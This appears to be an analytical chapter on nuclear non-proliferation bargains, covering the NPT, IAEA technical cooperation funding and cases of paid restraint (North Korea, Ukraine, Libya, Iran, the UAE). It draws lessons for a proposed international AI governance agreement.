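In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the nuclear powers and put it to peaceful use. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author describe the idea as a grand bargain in which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons development in exchange for peaceful technology and expertise. The offer also served American interests, because the United States had a large technical lead and wanted to contain Soviet influence.

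The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to military use. It never became the large store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had imagined. Countries got most of their reactors and fuel directly from suppliers such as the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada. Recipients usually promised only not to use those supplies for weapons, so they could still build a bomb with material from elsewhere.

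The NPT, which entered into force in 1970, closed that gap for the states that signed it. These are its main terms:

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Don't give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help non-nuclear states to make them |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Don't make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear states, and all suppliers | Accept IAEA inspection of all peaceful nuclear material; export nuclear supplies to non-nuclear states only under inspection |
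| IV | All parties | Respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and help others to use it, with regard for the needs of developing areas |
| VI | All parties, but mainly the nuclear-weapon states | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |

The treaty recognises a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear state, which makes it a restricted party. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties, so about 186 are restricted.

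Restricted parties make much more precise promises than they receive. Inspectors can check whether a state has diverted plutonium, and the IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council. Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but sets no amount or deadline and names nobody to judge whether a supplier has done enough. A restricted party that thinks it has received too little can complain, or withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

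### How a state gets help from the IAEA

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme mostly provides training, expert advice and equipment rather than cash. A government agrees its priorities with the IAEA in a medium-term plan and then submits an outline of each project it wants. The government and IAEA staff then design and appraise the projects, and the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approves the programme. In February 2026, the IAEA invited its members to submit outlines for 2028–2029 by the end of May, so a ministry that asked for a radiotherapy project that May might wait more than a year and a half for it to start.

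The IAEA also advised governments to use their allocation from the previous cycle as a guide when planning new national projects. That makes budgets more realistic, but a country's past allocation then shapes what it can ask for next, even if its needs have grown.

The main source of money is the Technical Cooperation Fund. IAEA members agree a target each year, and every member has a suggested share of it, but payment is voluntary. Donors can add "extrabudgetary" contributions for purposes they choose, and recipients pay part of the cost of their own national projects. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives these totals, in millions of euros and before inflation:

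| Source | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' payments to the fund | 65.6 | 80.7 | 91.2 |
| Other income of the fund, including recipients' payments | 0.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Extrabudgetary contributions | 11.9 | 44.1 | 34.1 |
| Help in kind | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **78.9** | **129.1** | **135.4** |

In 2024, members paid 95.0 percent of the fund's €96 million target. Of the 177 members with a share to pay, 111 paid in full, 16 paid in part and 50 paid nothing. Most of the 50 had tiny shares, but Spain's unpaid share was almost €2 million, by far the largest. The United States paid nearly all of its share, which is a quarter of the target.

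The payment rate for 2025 is less settled. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set a target of €98 million. At the Board's meeting in June 2026, the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, said members had paid 99.6 percent of it by the end of 2025. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) gave 96.6 percent at the same meeting. The difference is about €3 million, and either figure would be an improvement on 2024. Japan was the largest extrabudgetary donor in 2025. EU states and the European Commission together contributed more than €26 million that year, according to the EU's statement to the Board (2026).

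The IAEA's technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed, according to the agency's head. Health and nutrition was the main field, followed by food and agriculture, then nuclear knowledge. Health and food again led spending in 2025, with safety and security also among the three largest fields. Typical projects train cancer specialists, use isotopes to trace groundwater, or sterilise insects with radiation to control pests. Most of this work is useful to poor countries even if they never build a nuclear power station.

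### Did the help match Article IV's promise?

The 2024 total averages just under €900,000 per recipient. The programme raised about €1.1 billion in the ten years to 2024, which would not pay for one large modern power reactor. Small grants can do a lot of good, particularly in a country with only a few radiotherapy machines, but they are a modest return for a permanent promise to give up nuclear weapons.

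Besides technical cooperation, Article IV covers the right to buy nuclear technology. Around two dozen restricted parties generate nuclear power, most of them rich or middle-income countries that paid for their reactors. South Africa is the only one in Africa. The right to buy a reactor is of little use to a government that can't afford one or whose electricity grid is too small for it. The G-77 and China are therefore interested in small modular reactors, which could suit countries with limited grids.

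Their main complaint is that money for technical cooperation is not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The figures partly support this. Members' payments to the fund have been fairly reliable, staying between 92 and 99 percent of the target every year from 2015 to 2024. Extrabudgetary money has been far less steady, rising from €12.3 million in 2019 to €44.1 million in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, then falling to €23.5 million in 2021. It fell again in 2025, as did the programme's total new resources, while the number of countries asking for help continued to grow.

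Whether the fund for developing countries has enough money depends more on its target than on members' failure to meet it. If every member had paid in full in 2024, the fund would have gained only another €4.8 million. Contributions to it are voluntary, whereas members are legally obliged to pay the assessed contributions that finance most of the IAEA's other work, including inspections, and which came to €423.3 million that year. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres again asked governments for predictable funding in September 2026.

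The G-77 and China also object to delayed or denied equipment, and to visa restrictions that keep experts and trainees from travelling. They don't want donors to make help conditional on nuclear security measures or on the UN's development goals. Donors have some reason to want such conditions, since a radiotherapy source can be dangerous in the wrong hands. Recipients fear that each new condition will give donors another reason to refuse help.

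Iran has made a sharper version of this complaint. Its representative said in 2026, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA, that the IAEA had rejected some Iranian experts, that applicants had been unable to register for training courses, and that equipment and reference materials were months late. He argued that the IAEA was relying on Security Council resolutions that had expired. Western governments hold that those resolutions came back into force in September 2025. Article IV ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to compliance with the treaty, and the IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so Iran has a weaker claim than a state in good standing. But the treaty has no neutral body to decide how much help a state loses after a breach.

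Technical cooperation is also a poor example of compensation for signing the NPT, because states qualify for it by joining the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have never signed the NPT, and Pakistan has long received IAEA help. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT therefore gives up nuclear weapons in return for access to a programme that states outside the treaty can also use.

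### Did civilian help spread nuclear weapons?

The same knowledge can serve both a power station and a weapons programme. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that ran with heavy water from the United States. Researchers have since studied whether India was an exception.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the best-known statistical study, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military disputes, Fuhrmann found that states that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats. He found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors,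 raised the risk. He argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed.

About 80 percent of the countries that started weapons programmes in Fuhrmann's study did so after receiving civilian help. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available. Civilian cooperation was so common that most states with any interest in nuclear technology would have received some, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the help led to weapons programmes. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so even if civilian help greatly increased a state's chance of building them, the great majority of recipients would still not have done so.

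In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used data on the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme from 1971 to 2001 and found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and includes enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps that can produce material for a bomb. Their result is narrower than Fuhrmann's and gives much less reason to worry about crop research or cancer treatment, which now receive most of the programme's money.

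States that already wanted weapons may also have sought more help, which could produce these results even if the help had no effect. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and half of them will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive help. Because nuclear expertise is useful to them, 16 of the 20 obtain civilian help, compared with 40 of the other 80. Eight of the 56 recipients then start weapons programmes, or 14 percent, compared with two of the 44 states without help, or less than 5 percent. Recipients are about three times as likely to start a programme, even though the help did not affect any state's decision.

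Suppliers' choices can create the same problem. A great power may sell reactors to an ally because the ally has dangerous neighbours, which also give the ally a reason to want the bomb. Researchers can control for visible threats but have no good measure of a government's secret intentions. The Indian case shows that civilian help can contribute to a weapon once a state wants one, but it is harder to show that such help makes a state want one.

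Two other studies reach narrower conclusions. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) finds that states are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they have received sensitive help, which he defines as weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes increase a state's technical ability, but argues that they also attract attention that makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and give the state more to lose from sanctions.

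Miller studies power programmes while Fuhrmann studies cooperation agreements, so both could be right. The combined evidence suggests that the type of help matters more than the amount. A supplier can reduce the danger of proliferation by withholding enrichment and reprocessing, but the same technologies would make a recipient less dependent on foreign fuel.

### India's exemption from the rules

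After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless that state accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities. NPT parties endorsed the same condition in 1995. The condition gave restricted parties an advantage over non-parties, because a state that kept a weapons programme outside inspection would lose access to most of the world's nuclear trade.

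In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from that condition at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer ties with India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspection, eventually including 14 of its 22 power reactors. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. India kept its weapons, left its military facilities uninspected and did not join the NPT.

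India thus obtained one of the treaty's most valuable benefits without joining it or giving up the weapons it was meant to prevent. The states that had accepted the treaty's restrictions lost their advantage over non-parties and received nothing in return. The exemption did bring more reactors under inspection, and its supporters could reasonably argue that thirty years of isolation had not persuaded India to disarm.

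Exempting a non-party from the trade restrictions may have weakened the reason to join. Suppose nuclear trade is worth 3 units to a state and keeping the option of a bomb is worth 2. If only parties can trade, the state does better by joining. If it thinks non-parties may eventually get an exemption, refusing is worth 2 plus some chance of another 3, so the state would refuse if it put that chance above one in three.

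Few states could expect the treatment India received, however. India was a very large market and a possible counterweight to China, and it had nuclear weapons it would not give up. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. No state has left the NPT because of India's exemption, and nearly every state had already joined by 2008, so there is little evidence that the exemption affected membership. An AI club would face this problem much earlier, while many states were still deciding whether to sign. If members later gave a powerful non-party access on good terms, other states would learn that they could benefit from holding out.

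### Disarmament and the 2026 Review Conference

NPT parties usually hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the latest one ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Delegates broadly supported peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which do not appear to have been the main difficulty. The last draft kept a section on them, along with general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

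The immediate cause of the failure was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities under IAEA inspection. The conference president saw no consensus and never put the document forward. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked a fallback agreement on improving the review process.

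Even without the dispute over Iran, restricted parties would have gained little on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball say the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the text, though they were quarrelling about much else. According to the United Nations, negotiators cut or weakened several passages between the first draft and the last, including criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals, language on a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and stronger wording on legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. A coalition of six non-nuclear states, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility.

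Negotiators also removed the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle its members to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to renew it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process and new pledges on disarmament. Restricted parties could then no longer make renewal depend on results. Their only remaining leverage was the threat to leave, which few of them want to carry out because the treaty also restrains their neighbours.

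The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, largely because of American and Russian cuts. But the cuts followed the end of the Cold War more closely than any demand from non-nuclear states, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals has expired. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers after the conference that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their non-proliferation promises whatever happened to disarmament.

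The conference also gives reason for caution about the second component of NPT+, agreed norms among the holders. The last draft dropped an earlier reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) faults the conference for not addressing the links between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

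AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the nuclear bargain may not work for AI. AI has far wider civilian uses than nuclear technology. It has no input that a club can control as tightly as enriched uranium or plutonium. Its strategic value increases gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

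The nuclear bargain needs a line between what states may have and what they may not, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium to mark it. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" form and that nobody can yet reliably verify whether an advanced system is safe. A model that designs medicines may be able to design poisons, and no physical test will separate the two uses.

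Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, replies that advanced chips can serve largely the same purpose in AI controls as enriched uranium does in nuclear controls. Few companies make the chips, and the data centres needed for frontier training are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity.

AI Frontiers accepts that the supply chain is concentrated but expects the advantage to fade. It cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China and argues that Chinese companies may eventually make comparable chips. Better algorithms, which keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, may matter even more. A bomb requires a physical minimum of plutonium, so inspectors can look for roughly the same quantities as they did decades ago. Nobody knows of such a minimum for the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI.

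Belfield's reply therefore works well for the largest training runs in the near future, but less well for stolen models or for smaller programmes that use more efficient methods. It also answers the objection about control better than the objection about civilian uses. Chips can be used to distinguish large training runs from small ones, but a state barred from large runs may still want one for entirely peaceful reasons.

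The third objection is weaker against a club concerned only with transformative AI. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. With less advanced AI, gradual gains in capability would complicate the bargain. A nuclear test is usually unmistakable, but the parties to an AI agreement could argue for years about whether a restricted party had crossed the threshold, while the members' lead kept growing.

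Hatz and her co-author suggest basing limits on capabilities instead of hardware. Under what they call if-then commitments, developers could continue their work unless tests showed that a system had reached a dangerous capability the parties had defined in advance. States could use and develop a wider range of AI than under a strict limit on chips. But this would require reliable tests and enough access to run them, and a state might object to showing its best models to foreign inspectors.

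The difference in civilian uses also affects how much compensation might be needed. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and restricted parties remained free to use it, so most of them gave up only a weapon they had no plans to build. By contrast, the IMF estimates that restricted access to AI would cost about 1 percent of GDP. For a country with a GDP of €50 billion, that is about €500 million a year, more than 500 times the average recipient's share of IAEA technical cooperation.

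## What happened when individual states were paid for nuclear restraint?

North Korea, Ukraine, Libya and Iran each gave up nuclear weapons or accepted limits on a nuclear programme in return for energy, money, sanctions relief or promises about their security. The limits lasted about eight years in North Korea and three and a half in Iran. Ukraine and Libya never rebuilt what they gave up, but governments that had negotiated their disarmament later attacked them.

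North Korea, Libya and Iran were already restricted parties under the NPT when they received special offers. Other governments made these offers because they believed the three states were breaking the treaty's rules or might leave it. Ukraine became a restricted party as part of its bargain. The reactors planned for North Korea would have cost $4.6 billion, thousands of times what an average recipient of routine IAEA help gets in a year. A state that threatened to break its promise could therefore get a far larger offer than one that kept it.

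### North Korea: oil and reactors for a plutonium freeze

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. It later signed the *Agreed Framework* (1994) with the United States. North Korea promised to freeze a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for separating plutonium. It also agreed to let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and to dismantle all of these facilities eventually. In return, the United States would arrange for a consortium to build two modern reactors, of a type less useful for making bombs, by 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would also get heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year.

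American officials described the oil as a way to "compensate" North Korea for the energy it was giving up. The three reactors that North Korea froze would have had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts and the two replacements about 2,000, so most of the offer was an inducement rather than compensation. It was also partly a loan, because North Korea was to repay the cost of the replacements without interest over 20 years, starting after a three-year grace period. If they cost $4.6 billion and North Korea would otherwise have borrowed at 5 percent, those terms were worth about $1.9 billion to it.

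Most of the oil arrived, although some shipments were late. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to carry out the deal. KEDO had delivered more than 2.91 million tonnes by November 2001, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. That is a little over nine-tenths of what the original schedule implied. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2012) puts American spending through KEDO at $403.7 million.

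The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO signed the main construction contract in December 1999, more than five years after the agreement, and poured the first concrete in August 2002. By then the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO's members had argued about who would pay, and after North Korea tested a missile in August 1998, Congress cut the $35 million budget for oil and Japan suspended $1 billion in reactor funding. Both reversed their decisions in October, but the American money came with conditions about missiles, which the 1994 text had not mentioned.

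*US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994) promised that Clinton would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and interim energy, but he had no power to appropriate money. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes the deal as an executive agreement in which Congress would play a critical role. Clinton could sign it alone, but he couldn't commit Congress or his successor to it.

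The bargain broke down in late 2002, after American intelligence found that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its frozen facilities and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006, when it was 34.5 percent complete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumho Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. KEDO's members had spent $1.56 billion, including $1.13 billion from South Korea. North Korea kept about $44.5 million worth of construction equipment and tested its first nuclear weapon five months after the project ended.

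KEDO blames the termination on North Korea's continued failure to take the agreed steps. North Korea did cheat, but the payers were also years late in delivering the reactors, and some members of the new American administration wanted the deal to fail. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the enrichment finding "the hammer I had been looking for". Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it would have pursued enrichment if the reactors had arrived on time.

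The deal did freeze North Korea's plutonium program for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, said in 2003 that the country could otherwise have had as many as 100 weapons by then. This upper estimate presumably assumes that the larger reactors would have been finished and running.

Later attempts were smaller and shorter. Between 2007 and 2009 the United States spent $146 million on fuel oil and $45 million on disabling North Korean facilities, until North Korea left the talks and tested another weapon. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to a moratorium on nuclear and long-range missile tests, and the United States announced 240,000 tonnes of food aid. The deal collapsed six weeks later, when North Korea launched a rocket. The United States had also given about $708 million in food aid since 1995, mostly in response to famine, and counting it as payment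 for nuclear restraint would more than double the apparent price.

### Ukraine: warheads for fuel and assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily use the weapons. According to the magazine Asterisk, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all traded their Soviet weapons for economic and security assistance.

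The United States, Russia and Ukraine settled the main terms in January 1994. Russia would take the warheads and, as compensation for the uranium in them, supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first ten months Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get the exchange started and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

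The part of the bargain that exchanged warheads for fuel worked. Each side gave something up at each stage, and Ukraine could see the fuel arriving while it still had warheads to withhold.

The security promises were weaker. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, signed as Ukraine joined the NPT, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could have left the NPT, but that would not have brought back the warheads it had given up.

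Ukraine therefore lost security after it had received the material payments, even though it had not cheated. It is harder to say that disarmament caused the invasion. Global Security Review accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Ukraine had kept its weapons, but says the case supports the argument that an independent deterrent may be more reliable than outside guarantees. Ukraine would first have had to take control of the warheads and learn to maintain them, probably under Russian and American pressure.

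### Libya: an end to isolation

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan but was still far from having a weapon. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents.

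Libya's main reward was an end to its isolation. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004 and released about $1.3 billion in frozen assets. It restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. No treaty set out an exchange, and there was no fixed sum for disarming.

In a separate settlement in 2003, Libya itself agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in instalments as the United Nations and the United States lifted their restrictions. This makes it difficult to tell which concession led to which benefit. American sanctions also had several causes, and Libya had been trying to end them for years.

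In 2011 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, used force against an uprising. The UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and a NATO-led air campaign that included the United States and Britain helped the rebels overthrow him. Nobody had formally promised to defend his government, but North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare it for invasion. The intervention made the next offer of this kind harder to believe.

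### Iran: sanctions relief that one payer could end

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme without closing it. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, together with the European Union. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, got rid of about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, and accepted closer inspection. It also agreed that for 15 years it would hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, enriched to at most 3.67 percent.

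In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed the first steps, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. This released assets that already belonged to Iran, and the US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use about $50 billion of them. The United States also paid Iran $1.7 billion that month, formally as a separate matter, to settle a dispute over an arms deal from before the 1979 revolution. Iran's oil exports recovered quickly, but many foreign banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained.

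The JCPOA had an unusual protection against Iranian cheating. Any of the other parties could allege a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. Iran had no comparable protection and could only reduce its own compliance if the sanctions came back.

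President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The other parties wanted to continue but could not replace what Iran lost, because American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with it. A European channel set up to let payments continue completed a single transaction before it closed in 2023. An AI club whose models and chips came mostly from American companies would have the same weakness, whatever its other members promised.

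Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities that month, and the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* treats Iran's ability and desire to rebuild as open questions. Britain, France and Germany then used the JCPOA's procedure to restore UN sanctions in September 2025. Iran disputes the restoration, and the disagreement continued at the failed NPT conference of May 2026.

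The JCPOA first broke down when one of the paying states reversed its policy. Iran began breaching the deal after that, and the attacks came six years after the first breaches. Critics had argued that the deal's main limits would expire too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and regional conduct. Those objections are reasons to think the original terms were wrong, but they don't show that Iran had failed to keep its commitments.

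### Buying out a programme before it starts

In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argues that the United States should make its offers much earlier, "buying out" a state's interest in enrichment and reprocessing with political, economic and military help before it has built anything. The NPT lets states build enrichment and reprocessing plants as long as they accept inspection. Refusing to sell the technology works less well than it once did, because France, Russia and eventually China can supply nuclear services with fewer conditions. Punishing allies also hurts the United States.

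Waiting makes restraint more expensive to buy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant would cost $5 billion to build and be worth $6 billion to the state that built it. Before construction, the state would give up a net gain of $1 billion by agreeing not to build, so an offer slightly above that should persuade it. Once it has spent the $5 billion, it would lose $6 billion in value by closing the plant. Companies, officials and workers would by then also have a stake in keeping it open. Volpe accordingly thinks that inducements have little chance with the mature programmes of Japan and South Korea, but might work with Saudi Arabia or Jordan.

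Early offers attract pretenders, whom an AI club would also have to screen out. Announcing a plan is easy, and there is very little to inspect before construction, so a state could threaten to start a programme just to be paid for dropping it. Volpe recognises a high risk of this moral hazard. He also expects strong objections from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, if the United States insists on legally binding promises to give up technology that the NPT allows.

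### Why did the United Arab Emirates accept?

The United Arab Emirates is the best-known state to have accepted such limits early. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States took effect in December 2009 and legally bars it from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. Volpe notes that Taiwan accepted the same restriction, while Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted it.

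The UAE was not paid in the ordinary sense. It bought four reactors from a South Korean-led group for about $20 billion, financed largely with its own money and loans. Washington gave it permission to use American technology and a reputation that reassured other suppliers. The UAE had already said in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium, so its agreement with Washington mostly made an existing policy binding.

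The UAE also gave up little by renouncing enrichment. It had no plant to close, and four reactors would not have justified the expense of one when it could import fuel. It wanted electricity quickly, and renouncing enrichment set it apart from Iran. South Korea, by contrast, had a large nuclear industry and wanted the option to reprocess its growing stock of spent fuel. Jordan had uranium deposits, and Saudi Arabia wanted to keep pace with Iran.

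The UAE can also ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another non-nuclear state in the Middle East better terms. Its concern about being left behind was reasonable. In 2015, after the JCPOA had accepted enrichment in Iran, press reports suggested that the UAE might want the same right. A restricted party in an AI agreement could ask for a similar clause, which would burden the club only if it later rewarded a state that had held out.

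### The IAEA fuel bank

Some states say they want to enrich uranium themselves because a foreign supplier might cut off their fuel. In response, the IAEA created a bank of low-enriched uranium, which it owns and stores in Kazakhstan, one of the states that gave up Soviet weapons. The bank can hold 90 tonnes, enough to supply a typical large reactor for about three years. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years. A third came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and $10 million from the UAE. The bank received its first uranium in October 2019.

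A state can buy fuel from the bank only if its normal supply has failed for non-commercial reasons and it has no other source. It must pay the market price, have accepted inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities and have no unresolved finding that it diverted nuclear material. In practice, the bank therefore serves states that have accepted restrictions. India and Pakistan don't qualify because they keep some facilities outside inspection.

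No state appears to have drawn on the fuel bank, though it can still be useful as insurance. There is little sign that it has persuaded any state to abandon enrichment. It protects against losing a fuel supply, which matters less to a government that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep the option of building a bomb. For the same reason, an older AI model held in reserve would not satisfy a state that wanted the power that comes from building its own.

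### Do security guarantees reduce the demand for weapons?

For many states, protection has been a more important reward than money. During the Cold War, both superpowers offered protection to allies that did not seek nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) compared many states statistically and studied the history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduced the tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

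Some earlier studies found that a defence pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to seek the bomb, while others found no effect. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014) reports that Bleek and Lorber used better data and identified why the earlier results conflicted. They found the same pattern whether they looked at states exploring, pursuing or acquiring weapons.

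As with the research on civilian nuclear help, the great powers' choices about who receives guarantees could distort the results. They may give guarantees to the allies most tempted to build a bomb, which would hide some of the benefit, or to states that would not have built one anyway, which would exaggerate it. Since very few states have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, a handful of cases can also strongly affect the results.

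Security guarantees may also work partly as threats. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally before the ally gives up its nuclear ambitions. On that account, protection works because the protector can withdraw it. Like access to an AI model, it would give a club leverage over a recipient that could lose it.

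More recent evidence suggests that doubts about protection matter, but only modestly. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from 16 European NATO members rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons on a scale of one to five. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning their country, and to 2.18 when they imagined it threatening to do so unless their country spent more on defence. Because these situations were hypothetical, the answers are weak evidence of what governments would do.

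The Belfer Center's task force thinks that, apart from Iran, the states most likely to seek the bomb soon are American allies or security partners. If so, even the most successful form of compensation has to continue for as long as the restraint is meant to last.

### Which bargains held longest?

| Bargain | How long restraint lasted | What the payers delivered | Cheating by the recipient | Later reversal or attack |
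|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Plutonium freeze, 8 years | Most of the oil, no reactors | Secret enrichment | American policy hardened from 2001 |
| Ukraine | Since 1996 | Fuel and dismantling aid | None | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya | Since 2003 | Sanctions relief and diplomatic relations | No known nuclear cheating | NATO-led intervention in 2011 |
| Iran | Full limits, about 3.5 years | Sanctions relief for under 3 years | None found by the IAEA before the American exit | American exit in 2018, attacks in 2025 |
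| UAE | Since 2009 | Access to American technology | None known | None |

Restraint lasted longest where the state gave up least. The UAE had no enrichment plant, Libya was far from a bomb and Ukraine could not readily use its warheads. North Korea and Iran had capabilities that were more useful to them, and gave them up only in part. Exchanging concessions and benefits quickly also seems to have helped. Ukraine and Libya received much of the material benefit within about two years, whereas North Korea's main reward was due nine years after it signed and never came.

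The UAE and America's protected allies have a further advantage, because both sides of each bargain still gain from it every year. The UAE needs fuel, parts and goodwill for its reactors, and the allies need protection. The parties to Libya's and Ukraine's bargains had much less reason to keep them once the two countries had given up their weapons and equipment.

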